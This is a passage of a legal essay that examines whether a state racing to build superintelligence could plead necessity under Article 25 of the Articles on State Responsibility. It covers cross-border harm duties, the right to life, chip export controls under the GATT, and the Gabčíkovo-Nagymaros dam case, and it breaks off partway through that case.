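# The international law defense of necessity applied to AI development

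## What a plea of necessity is and what a racing state would have to plead

In international law, a plea of necessity is a state's claim that it broke an obligation because nothing else could save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. If the plea succeeds, the breach does not count as a wrong. Article 25 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out the conditions. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the text. States have relied on necessity, or something close to it, in disputes over unpaid debts, seal hunting and an unfinished dam.

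The plea may be relevant to AI because states are now competing to build the most capable systems first and to stay ahead. Some advocates of this race describe losing it as a threat to national survival, and lawyers have long been willing to relax legal obligations to protect that kind of interest.

### The argument for racing, put as a plea

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) carefully sets out the case for racing in order to attack it. The case's central premise is that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, gains a decisive lead, one large enough to impose its will on other states. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons and expected those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". It also quotes Dario Amodei,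 the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level general AI first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise holds only if military capability would jump very fast, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a nuclear power that lost the race could still threaten to retaliate. A further assumption is that states race to survive and have no wish to expand. A lawyer would want to keep that assumption, because a wish for dominance would be hard to defend as an essential interest.

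The writers whom Katzke and Futerman quote are arguing about strategy, so the legal argument has to be constructed. At its strongest, it might run as follows. A rival is close to superintelligence. Whoever gets there first will be able to disarm and command everyone else, and from then on no protest, treaty or threat of retaliation will help. A state that waits for proof will act too late. Some of its obligations slow it down, perhaps a duty to consult its neighbours about dangerous activities or a promise to limit the size of its AI systems. It cannot trust the rival to hold back in return. So it sets those obligations aside, only as far as it must and only while the danger lasts, because its survival outweighs any duty of that sort.

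Old authority supports the last step. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes an 1832 dispute in which Portugal seized British subjects' property to feed its troops, despite a treaty. The British government's own lawyers advised that the treaties were not "of so stubborn and unbending a nature" as to deny Portugal the means indispensable to its safety or its very existence. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, similarly defends the plea as a safety valve, because international law "must sometimes bend so that it does not break".

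But survival arguments have also failed. In the Russian Indemnity arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire explained its late payment of a debt to Russia partly by its desperate finances. Russia conceded that a treaty duty may weaken if the very existence of the state is in danger. The tribunal accepted that principle but called it a "manifest exaggeration" to suppose that paying the sum, about six million francs, would have imperilled the empire. The test was whether paying this particular debt would have destroyed the empire, not whether its finances were desperate in general. A racing state would likewise have to show that performing the duty it broke would have put it in peril. Even alarming progress by a rival would not be enough by itself.

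### Why the Articles carry weight

The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty, so no state has signed or ratified them. The ILC adopted them in August 2001, 45 years after its first report on the subject. Bodansky and Crook, in *Introduction and Overview*, call the work one of the ILC's longest projects. In December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution that took note of the Articles and commended them to the attention of governments. Tams (2002) points out that this crucial passage is matter-of-fact.

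The ILC articles draw their force from customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states follow them and accept them as law. The ILC's drafting alone does not make an article binding. The ILC described its work as both codification and "progressive development", so parts of the text restate existing custom and other parts may go beyond it.

Whether customary international law recognizes necessity was once in serious doubt. In 1990 the tribunal in the Rainbow Warrior arbitration between New Zealand and France called the ILC's draft on necessity "controversial". In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, decided a case between Hungary and Slovakia about a dam project on the Danube. It held that necessity is a ground "recognized by customary international law" and that the main conditions in the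 ILC's draft reflect custom. Both governments had relied on the draft as a suitable formulation, so the court did not face a real challenge to it. Still, Manton also concludes that the plea is solidly grounded in custom, and the balance of authority now clearly supports that view. A racing state would gain little by disputing it, because rejecting Article 25 would leave the state with no plea of necessity unless it could prove that custom contains a looser version.

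### The conditions in Article 25

Article 25 has two paragraphs. The first contains what the state must show, and the second contains two bars that defeat the plea "in any case". Split into their parts, with the International Law Commission's explanations, they come to six conditions:

- Essential interest: the state must be protecting something weighty enough to justify a breach, which depends on the facts of each case and may be an interest of the state, its people or the international community.
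- Grave and imminent peril: the danger to that interest must be serious and close, and the state must establish it objectively, since a mere fear that it is possible will not do.
- Only way: the state must have had no lawful means of protecting the interest, even a costlier or less convenient one, and cooperation with other states counts among the means.
- No serious harm to others' essential interests: the breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
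- No exclusion by the obligation itself: the plea fails if the broken rule rules it out, expressly or by implication.
- No contribution: the plea fails if the state helped to bring about the emergency in a substantial way.

A state must meet all six conditions to have a defence. The ICJ said in 1997 that they must be satisfied "cumulatively". Under Article 26, no excuse in the Articles can cover the breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that allows no departure, such as the ban on aggression.

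Under Article 25, necessity "may not be invoked" unless certain conditions are met. The ILC chose this negative wording because it was concerned about abuse, and it expected the plea to be available only rarely. It also put the burden of proof on the state that seeks the excuse, partly because that state is often the only one that knows the facts. This burden would be awkward in an AI race, because the best evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead would probably be secret intelligence, and the best evidence that the state had no other choice would be in its own plans. To be believed, a government would have to reveal a good deal of both.

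A deeper difficulty is that evidence for one condition can count against another. The greater the lead that superintelligence would give, the graver the peril from a rival who gets it first, and the graver the threat that the racing state's own project poses to everybody else. Katzke and Futerman argue on strategic grounds that, under the racers' own assumptions, a race would give rivals a reason to attack and would raise the risk of loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it. These considerations also matter legally under Article 25, because the ILC requires a reasonable assessment of all the competing interests, and the acting state's own view of them is not enough.

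### A plea presupposes a breach

Even if a state had to race, the Articles do not support the conclusion that it had a right to, because of a distinction that underlies the whole text.

The ILC distinguishes between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, such as keep a treaty or send troops across a border. Secondary rules determine what follows when a state breaks a primary rule, such as whether it must stop, apologise or pay. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Articles contain only secondary rules. The Articles therefore do not settle whether a state may train a very large AI model, which depends on the treaties and customs that bind that state.

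A state pleads necessity to excuse a breach of an international obligation. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaks an obligation that binds it. A private laboratory's conduct counts as the state's own if, for example, the laboratory acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that spends heavily on chips and data centres without breaking any obligation needs no plea, however reckless its neighbours think it is. The plea therefore becomes relevant only once somebody can name an obligation that racing would break, and there are fewer candidates than people alarmed by the race might expect.

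Even a successful plea leaves the broken obligation in place. The ILC describes the excuses in the Articles as "a shield rather than a sword". In the dam case, the ICJ said that proving necessity would have freed Hungary from responsibility for suspending the works, but would not have shown that Hungary had complied with its treaty or that the treaty had lapsed. The duty to comply revives when the emergency ends, and the state may owe compensation in the meantime. Necessity might therefore excuse a racing state for departing from a particular duty for a while, but it could not give the state a general licence to ignore any rule that stood in the way of superintelligence.

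### Why the plea would have to be necessity

The Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", which stop a breach from counting as a wrong: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A government would normally prefer to plead one of the other five over necessity, because Article 25 is so hard to satisfy, but none of the five fits the racing argument well.

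Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on something the other state has done. A state that invites foreign troops onto its territory cannot complain that they are there. A state whose ports a neighbour has bombed may strike the neighbour's airfields in self-defence. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, without force, against a state that broke the law first, meant to make it comply. For example, if one country unlawfully shuts out another's airlines, the injured country may suspend landing rights it owes the first. A rival that is only building better AI has given no consent and made no armed attack, and it may well have broken no rule.

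Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation, as when a storm drives a damaged military aircraft into foreign airspace. The ILC excludes cases in which a political or economic crisis has only made performance harder. Competitive pressure falls within this exclusion because the government can still choose how to respond. Distress allows a little more room for choice, but it covers only officials who act to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care. In December 1975, for example, Britain said that its naval vessels had entered Icelandic waters to shelter from severe weather. Iceland disputed this account but accepted that ships in distress could enter its waters.

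A case from 1893 shows how necessity differs from these. Russia feared that unrestricted hunting would wipe out a population of fur seals on the high seas, where no state had jurisdiction and no international rules applied. It banned the hunting by decree, and its foreign minister told the British ambassador that the approaching season made provisional measures an "absolute necessity". Britain had not attacked Russia or wronged it, no Russian lives were at stake, and Russia was able to leave the hunters alone. It chose to interfere with other people's freedom for the sake of something it thought more important. Necessity is unusual, and its conditions are strict, because it can excuse a state for acting against another that is entirely innocent. Like Russia, a racing state would be choosing to act against states that may have done nothing wrong.

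Military necessity is a separate concept from the plea of necessity. It is part of the laws of war, and some of their rules allow for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for instance, forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns against confusing military necessity with the plea. The laws of war already assume an emergency, and the ICRC adds that they leave no room for the plea except where one of their own rules provides for it. The plea also differs from what the philosopher Michael Walzer called a supreme emergency. That is a moral argument that a community facing catastrophe may override even the rules of war, and it has no standing as a legal defence.

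### Who would judge the plea

The ICJ said in 1997 that the state concerned is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions for necessity. But in a dispute between the two leading AI powers, there might be no other judge with authority to decide.

The court can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have consented. One way to consent is to make a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States made such a declaration in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, after the court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the “World Court”* (2018). In mid-2024, 74 states accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. That list marks the United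 States' declaration as ended and does not include China. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has a declaration in force. A declaration generally applies only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation, so a government without one cannot easily sue or be sued.

Consent can also come from a clause in a particular treaty. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2008 study that found the United States was a party to more than 80 agreements with such clauses. Governments can withdraw from these agreements too. In 2018 Iran sued the United States over sanctions under a 1955 treaty of friendship, and Palestinian representatives sued it over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem under a protocol on diplomatic relations. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal from both instruments. Withdrawal alone could not stop the pending cases,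 because the court's jurisdiction is fixed on the day of filing. If states ever agree to limit AI, the court's jurisdiction over a later plea of necessity may depend on whether the treaty contains such a clause. Without one, the court might still give an advisory opinion, which does not need the consent of the states in dispute but does not bind them.

### What the plea does outside a courtroom

Most arguments about necessity have taken place between governments. The British advice of 1832 and the Russian letter of 1893 were both written for diplomacy, and Russia paired its claim with an offer to negotiate a longer-term settlement on sealing. A more recent dispute shows that such an argument can end without a ruling. In 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized a Spanish fishing vessel, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Canada said the arrest was necessary to stop overfishing of Greenland halibut.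 Spain replied that the seizure violated a fisheries convention to which Canada was a party, and the European Community protested. Within weeks Canada and the Community reached a settlement in which Canada agreed to release the ship and repeal the rules it had applied to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, and each side expressly kept its legal position. The ICJ found in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction over Spain's case, because Canada's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction excluded disputes over such measures. Canada's current declaration, from 2023, still excludes them.

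The law still makes a difference. A government that invokes necessity in effect concedes that its act would otherwise be a breach, and it shows the other side which facts to dispute: how close the danger was, what else the government could have tried, and who was hurt. Other governments can then decide whether to accept the excuse, and their reactions help shape custom, which consists of what states do and accept as law. A weak plea from a powerful state could loosen the rule for everyone if no other state objected.

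The plea also affects how the injured state may lawfully respond. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state may take countermeasures only against a state responsible for a wrongful act, and it must normally first call on that state to comply and offer to negotiate. If the plea of necessity is valid, there was no wrongful act, and retaliation that breaks an obligation is itself wrongful unless it has its own excuse. If the plea fails, the same retaliation may be lawful. Suppose one AI power breaks an agreed limit and pleads necessity, and its rival responds by suspending obligations of its own. With no court to settle the matter, each government would act on its own reading of Article 25, and each could sincerely believe the other had broken the law.

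## Which international obligations an AI race could break

A government can plead necessity only if it has broken an obligation. It is hard to find one that a state breaks by building ever more capable AI systems, the central activity of the AI race. As of December 2026, no treaty in force forbids states to train advanced AI models, limits the size of those models or requires states to ask permission before training them.

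The closest existing treaty to one restricting an AI race is a convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, adopted in May 2024. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. Each party must assess, by its own judgment, whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. A government racing for military superiority would classify its project as one or the other. The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems outright, but it is the law of one bloc, and Druzin and colleagues find that it does not directly address extinction either.

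International law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this principle to weapons in 1986, when it held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. The same reasoning probably applies to AI models. A court is also unlikely to create a ban that states have not agreed to. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ repeated that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down".

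A state may still act unlawfully while racing to develop AI. It might let its laboratories endanger people in other countries, or cut a rival off from the chips needed for AI. Sabotaging the rival's project could breach the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention. A future treaty limiting AI would create a duty that does not exist today.

### The duty to prevent serious harm across borders

The oldest obligation that an AI race could break comes from a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the ICJ held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

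The International Court of Justice discussed this duty most fully in its 2025 climate opinion, which the United Nations General Assembly had requested. It held that customary international law obliges all states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, even where it is difficult to say how much of the harm each state is responsible for. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another and could not apply to a cumulative, global process. The opinion is not binding, but it sets out what the court takes existing law to be.

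The standard is due diligence, the duty to take the care that one can reasonably expect of a state. A state is responsible for a disaster if it failed to take the measures within its power to prevent it, but not merely because the disaster happened.

The court also said that such care requires a state to have laws covering both public and private operators, and to enforce them. The state must seek out the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. It must also assess the risks of activities that may do significant harm abroad, and sometimes notify and consult other states. How much care is enough depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together, and on what the state can do, so a rich state with strong institutions has to do more than a poor one.

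If this duty covers AI, it is demanding for the leading AI powers, because they have the money and expertise and the laboratories are on their territory. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into the control systems of foreign power stations. The government has no rules on how the laboratory must secure the model and decides against making any because a rival is only months behind. Thieves then steal the model and use it to black out a neighbouring country. The government did not cause the blackout, but it knew of the danger, had the means to reduce it and chose not to.

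Whether the duty covers AI is less certain. The 1949 case supports applying it to AI, because that case was about mines, not pollution. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities also support this, since they cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, suggests that due diligence standards may inform what states and companies should do to prevent harm from AI.

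However, the court framed the duty throughout the climate opinion as one to protect the environment. It called the standard of care "stringent" partly because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established", a finding it based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. There is no comparable scientific consensus on the risk of losing control over AI. Druzin and colleagues concede that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. But the court also held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so uncertainty would not excuse a government that never looked into the risk.

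The duty most plausibly extends to AI that does physical damage abroad, as in the blackout example. If a state must take care over a smelter's fumes, it would be strange to exempt a system that could shut down a neighbour's hospitals. The International Law Commission's draft articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which would leave out lost jobs or a shift in market share. They would also leave out the harm that matters most to the racers, being weakened by a rival's success, so a state does not breach this duty just by getting ahead.

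A government can break its duty to assess environmental risks even if no significant harm is proved. In 2010 Costa Rica began building a road along its river border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects. It argued that an emergency exempted it, because Nicaragua had sent personnel into territory that both countries claimed. The ICJ found in 2015 that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm from the road, but that Costa Rica had still broken its duty to carry out an assessment. The court found no emergency that would justify skipping the assessment, because the road would take years to complete and Costa Rica had declared the emergency only after work began. It therefore did not decide whether an emergency could ever lift the duty. A state that skipped risk assessment for a multi-year programme of data centres could expect a similar ruling.

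The climate opinion contains a related duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. The court held that states need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at collective action. If this duty applied to AI, a government that refused even to discuss limits with its rivals would struggle to show that it had complied. Extending this duty to AI is a bigger step, however, because the court based it partly on states' shared interests in common resources, and rival AI laboratories have no obvious equivalent of a river or an atmosphere.

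Due diligence obligations also leave less room for a plea of necessity. What counts as reasonable care depends on the circumstances, so a government under real pressure would first argue that it did all it reasonably could. If it did, it has breached no obligation and needs no plea. Otherwise, it has to explain why taking less than reasonable care was the only way to safeguard an essential interest. It would probably say that testing and security took time it did not have. That argument might work if the delay would have given a rival a decisive lead, but it would hardly excuse a failure to write any safety rules at all.

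### The right to life and the precautionary principle

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under the version that states adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues contend that the principle now extends beyond environmental law. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets states take provisional health measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

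Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution with the right to life. Its main treaty source is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though they say it also binds states under customary international law. The right forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily and obliges it to protect them from other threats. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, requires states to act against threats that are "reasonably foreseeable", and it holds that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste-collection site and a reservoir near where people lived. Druzin and colleagues conclude that AI is another dangerous activity, and that states must regulate its licensing, operation, security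 and supervision.

The disputed status of the precautionary principle is a serious problem for this argument, as Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the ICJ declined to read the principle as shifting the burden of proof to the state proposing a risky activity.

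In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules. Precaution can make an existing duty of care stricter, but on that reading it does not by itself create a new duty to regulate AI. The argument for such a duty therefore has to rest mainly on the right to life.

A racing state could also invoke precaution, arguing that it should race because a rival's superintelligence is itself an uncertain and irreversible threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid both action and inaction. He does accept precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but the racing state would say that it faces two of those. The Rio wording partly addresses this argument because it concerns measures that prevent damage. If racing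 makes loss of control more likely, as Katzke and Futerman argue, speeding up a race is a doubtful example of such a measure.

Other critics object that regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that these benefits are substantial and certain while there is no consensus that AI threatens human existence, so regulation aimed at that threat should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio text requires measures to be cost-effective, meaning that states should choose the least expensive way to reach their goal. States need not show that the benefits of regulating outweigh all the benefits they give up. This is a fair reading, but it does not settle how much safety a state must aim for.

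Another weak point is how far a state's human rights duties extend abroad. The Covenant obliges a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The ICJ has read this to include people abroad who are under the state's jurisdiction, as in occupied territory. In the climate opinion, it declined to decide when else a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. If an American or Chinese model killed someone in Brazil, that person would not be under American or Chinese jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

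Druzin and colleagues rely here on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it dismissed claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions. The United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so an argument against China would have to rest on custom. The ICJ noted in 2025 that custom and treaties on human rights differ in scope.

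Extinction would also kill a state's own people, however, and its duty to protect them does not depend on whether its obligations extend abroad. A government that races because it takes warnings of mass death seriously cannot easily claim that the danger at home was unforeseeable. It should at least study the risk and have some rules for the laboratories. A duty to stop building is much harder to derive, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. In some settings the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues regard that test as too narrow for threats to society at large, but a cautious court might prefer it.

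If a racing state violated the right to life, a plea of necessity would probably fail. Article 25 bars the plea when the breached obligation excludes it. The Covenant lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but expressly not the right to life. That exclusion leaves little room for a government to invoke necessity.

### Chip export controls and the security exception

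The American restriction on chip exports to China is the clearest existing example of conduct in an AI race that may break a treaty. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting sales of advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. The rule also covers some goods that companies in other countries make with American technology.

Both countries are parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI generally forbids bans and quotas on exports, and Article I requires each party to give all the others the best treatment it gives any of them. China challenged the rules at the WTO in December 2022 (case DS615). It later pointed out that an updated version presumes approval for licences to countries other than China. It also alleged that the rules' real aim was to preserve America's technological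 edge, quoting an American statute about maintaining leadership in science and technology.

Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls it "a surprisingly close call" whether such controls violate the GATT. The texts of Articles I and XI seem to forbid them, but no WTO or GATT body has ever found that export controls violated the treaty's main obligations. China updated its complaint in January 2025, but the case had still not gone to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in spring 2026.

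If a dispute did go to a panel, the United States would rely on a security exception, a treaty clause that lets a party depart from the treaty to protect its security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a party take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of several headings. One covers trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Another covers action in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

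The United States reads the words "it considers" to mean that each state decides for itself what its security requires. In its response to China in January 2023, it described its export controls as a political matter that the WTO cannot review or resolve. A 1949 dispute shows why other states worry about this reading. Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and warned that practically everything could be an element of "war potential", but the other parties rejected the complaint. The same worry applies to AI chips, which can be used to train a weapons system or a translation program.

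No panel ruled on Article XXI until 2019. After Russia seized Crimea, it blocked Ukrainian road and rail traffic from crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine challenged this in Russia – Traffic in Transit, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a state's security decisions. The United States, as a third party, argued that no legal criteria existed for judging them.

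The panel held that a state largely decides for itself what its essential security interests are and which measures they require, but it must do so in good faith, and the measures must have a real connection to those interests. The panel itself decides, objectively, whether a war or other emergency exists. Russia won because its armed conflict with Ukraine was clearly such an emergency. The panel added that it did not matter which state was responsible for it.

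Later panels have been less willing to accept states' security arguments. In 2020 a panel found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster pirating Qatari television. In 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its duties on steel and aluminium and over its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The Hong Kong panel required a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, and found that American concern about repression in the city did not meet that standard.

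Jaffe therefore expects the United States to struggle if it describes competition with China as an emergency, but thinks the heading on military supplies is more promising. Chips are useful to armed forces, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban. But no panel has ruled on how much that heading covers, and it would be harder to apply to civilian chips. The good-faith requirement would probably cause less trouble, because American officials have said publicly that the controls are meant to impede China's military modernisation. Their case would be weaker if they defended the controls simply as a way to stay ahead.

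The security exception in Article XXI suits a state in an AI race much better than the necessity defense in Article 25. Under the exception, the state largely decides for itself whether its measure is necessary. It need not show that it had no other way to protect itself, or weigh the damage to the other side's essential interests. It can rely on the exception even if it helped cause the emergency, whereas a substantial contribution defeats a plea of necessity. Pleading necessity also means conceding a breach, but a state covered by the exception has not broken the treaty. A government lawyer would therefore try Article XXI first and might not need Article 25.

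Necessity might not be available as a fallback. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that the general rules on state responsibility do not apply to the extent that special rules govern the same matter. A panel could reason that Article XXI of the GATT already regulates emergencies and leaves no room for a second excuse with different conditions. The cases about Argentina's investment treaty also involved a dispute over whether a security clause replaces necessity or applies alongside it.

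States face little practical pressure to plead any defense. The United States has for years blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members left. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time on 24 February 2026, when 130 countries proposed to fill all seven seats. Yet it appealed to that body against a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. The ruling cannot become final while the appeal is pending, and no one is there to hear it. The United States could do the same if a panel ever ruled against its chip controls.

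China has also used export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses. It has since eased some of its mineral controls as part of a wider deal. Both governments can describe their measures as security policy, and neither has needed to admit a breach.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, so anyone who claims that racing breaches a state's obligations must also show that the state is responsible for the breach. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that human rights law does not bind companies directly. Under United Nations principles, businesses should respect human rights, but these principles are not legally binding.

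Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as a ministry or an army laboratory. It is also responsible for the conduct of a company that exercises governmental authority under the state's law or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. Supporting a group does not by itself make a state responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

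By that standard, subsidies, cheap electricity and large defence contracts would not make a company's training run an act of the state. Even state ownership is not enough by itself, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state when the state used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. A government that took charge of the leading laboratories in a new Manhattan Project would gain speed and secrecy, but it would also face much greater legal exposure, because it would answer directly for what they did on its orders.

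A state may be responsible for failing to control a company that races on its own account. The International Court of Justice explained in its climate opinion that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise in such cases, because the wrong is the state's own failure to regulate private actors with due diligence. The court cited its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, which shows that a state can be responsible both for failing to prevent private conduct and for adopting it. The militants who stormed the embassy in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but Iran was responsible for failing to protect the building. When Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation became Iran's own act. Similarly, if a government discovered that an AI company had hacked a foreign rival and then announced that the operation would continue, the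 operation would become the state's own act.

States can also incur responsibility before anyone uses a system. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state is responsible if it fails to ensure, during development or purchase, that military AI complies with its international obligations. Boutin is writing about armed forces but considers many of the arguments relevant to AI more broadly. On this view, a government that buys a system from a private laboratory must ensure at the time of purchase that the system complies.

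The state's role in the breach affects what a plea of necessity would have to justify. If the government ordered a dangerous training run, it must defend that decision. If it left the companies alone, it must show that having no safety rules was the only way to escape the peril. The second argument would be hard to win, because most governments could write rules that would delay their laboratories by only a few weeks.

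| Obligation | Racing conduct | Is it a breach? | Is a plea needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty ban on building advanced AI | Training ever more capable models | No, because no such treaty is in force | No |
| Duty to prevent serious cross-border harm | Letting laboratories build dangerous systems without safeguards or risk assessment | Probably, if the state ignored a risk of physical harm abroad, though no court has applied the duty to AI | Only if the state took less than reasonable care |
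| Right to life | Leaving the risk of mass death unregulated | Arguable for people at home, much weaker for people abroad | Yes, but the Covenant probably rules it out |
| GATT rules on exports | Restricting chip sales to a rival | A close call that no panel has decided | Probably not, because the state would use the security exception first |

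## Hungary's abandoned dam and the test of grave and imminent peril

A state that pleads necessity to excuse a breach must prove that a grave and imminent peril threatened an essential interest. The leading decision on this is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), about a dam that Hungary stopped building in 1989. Hungary feared for its drinking water and wildlife, and its Academy of Sciences had warned that nobody knew enough about the risks. Hungary's plea failed largely because a warning that risks are poorly understood does not prove a peril. Much of the case for racing to superintelligence rests on similar warnings.

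### The dam on the Danube

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams, locks and power plants on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted hydroelectricity, better navigation and protection from floods, and they promised to protect water quality and nature. They would share the costs and the electricity equally.

The larger power plant, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would stand on a canal carrying most of the river away from its old bed. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create a 60-square-kilometre reservoir to feed the canal. Gabčíkovo was to run mainly at hours of peak demand, which Hungary said would send a surge of water through the plant twice a day. A second Hungarian dam, downstream at Nagymaros, would smooth out the surges. The treaty described the project as a "single and indivisible operational system of works",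 so neither country could drop its part without disabling the whole.

Work began in 1978. In 1983 the two governments slowed it down at Hungary's request, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up by 15 months. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros while its scientists carried out new studies. It suspended work at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October. The Dunakiliti dam was 90% complete that spring and the one at Gabčíkovo 85%, but Nagymaros had little more than dykes and a temporary wall to keep water off the building site.

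After negotiations failed, Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. That October, Czechoslovakia closed the river with a substitute dam on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90% of the water into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, and the two governments jointly took it to the court.

Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It argued that only a trickle would have remained in the old river bed around Gabčíkovo. Groundwater would have fallen across most of the Szigetköz, the river plain on the Hungarian side, and the plants and animals there would have died out. Below Nagymaros, erosion would have lowered the river bed and reduced the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia called this account exaggeratedly pessimistic. It said the governments had never settled how the plant would run at peak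 hours, and that they could have modified the project to deal with most of the problems.

### How the court ruled

The court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for the region's environment related to an essential interest. It followed the International Law Commission (ILC) in holding that such an interest need not involve the state's existence.

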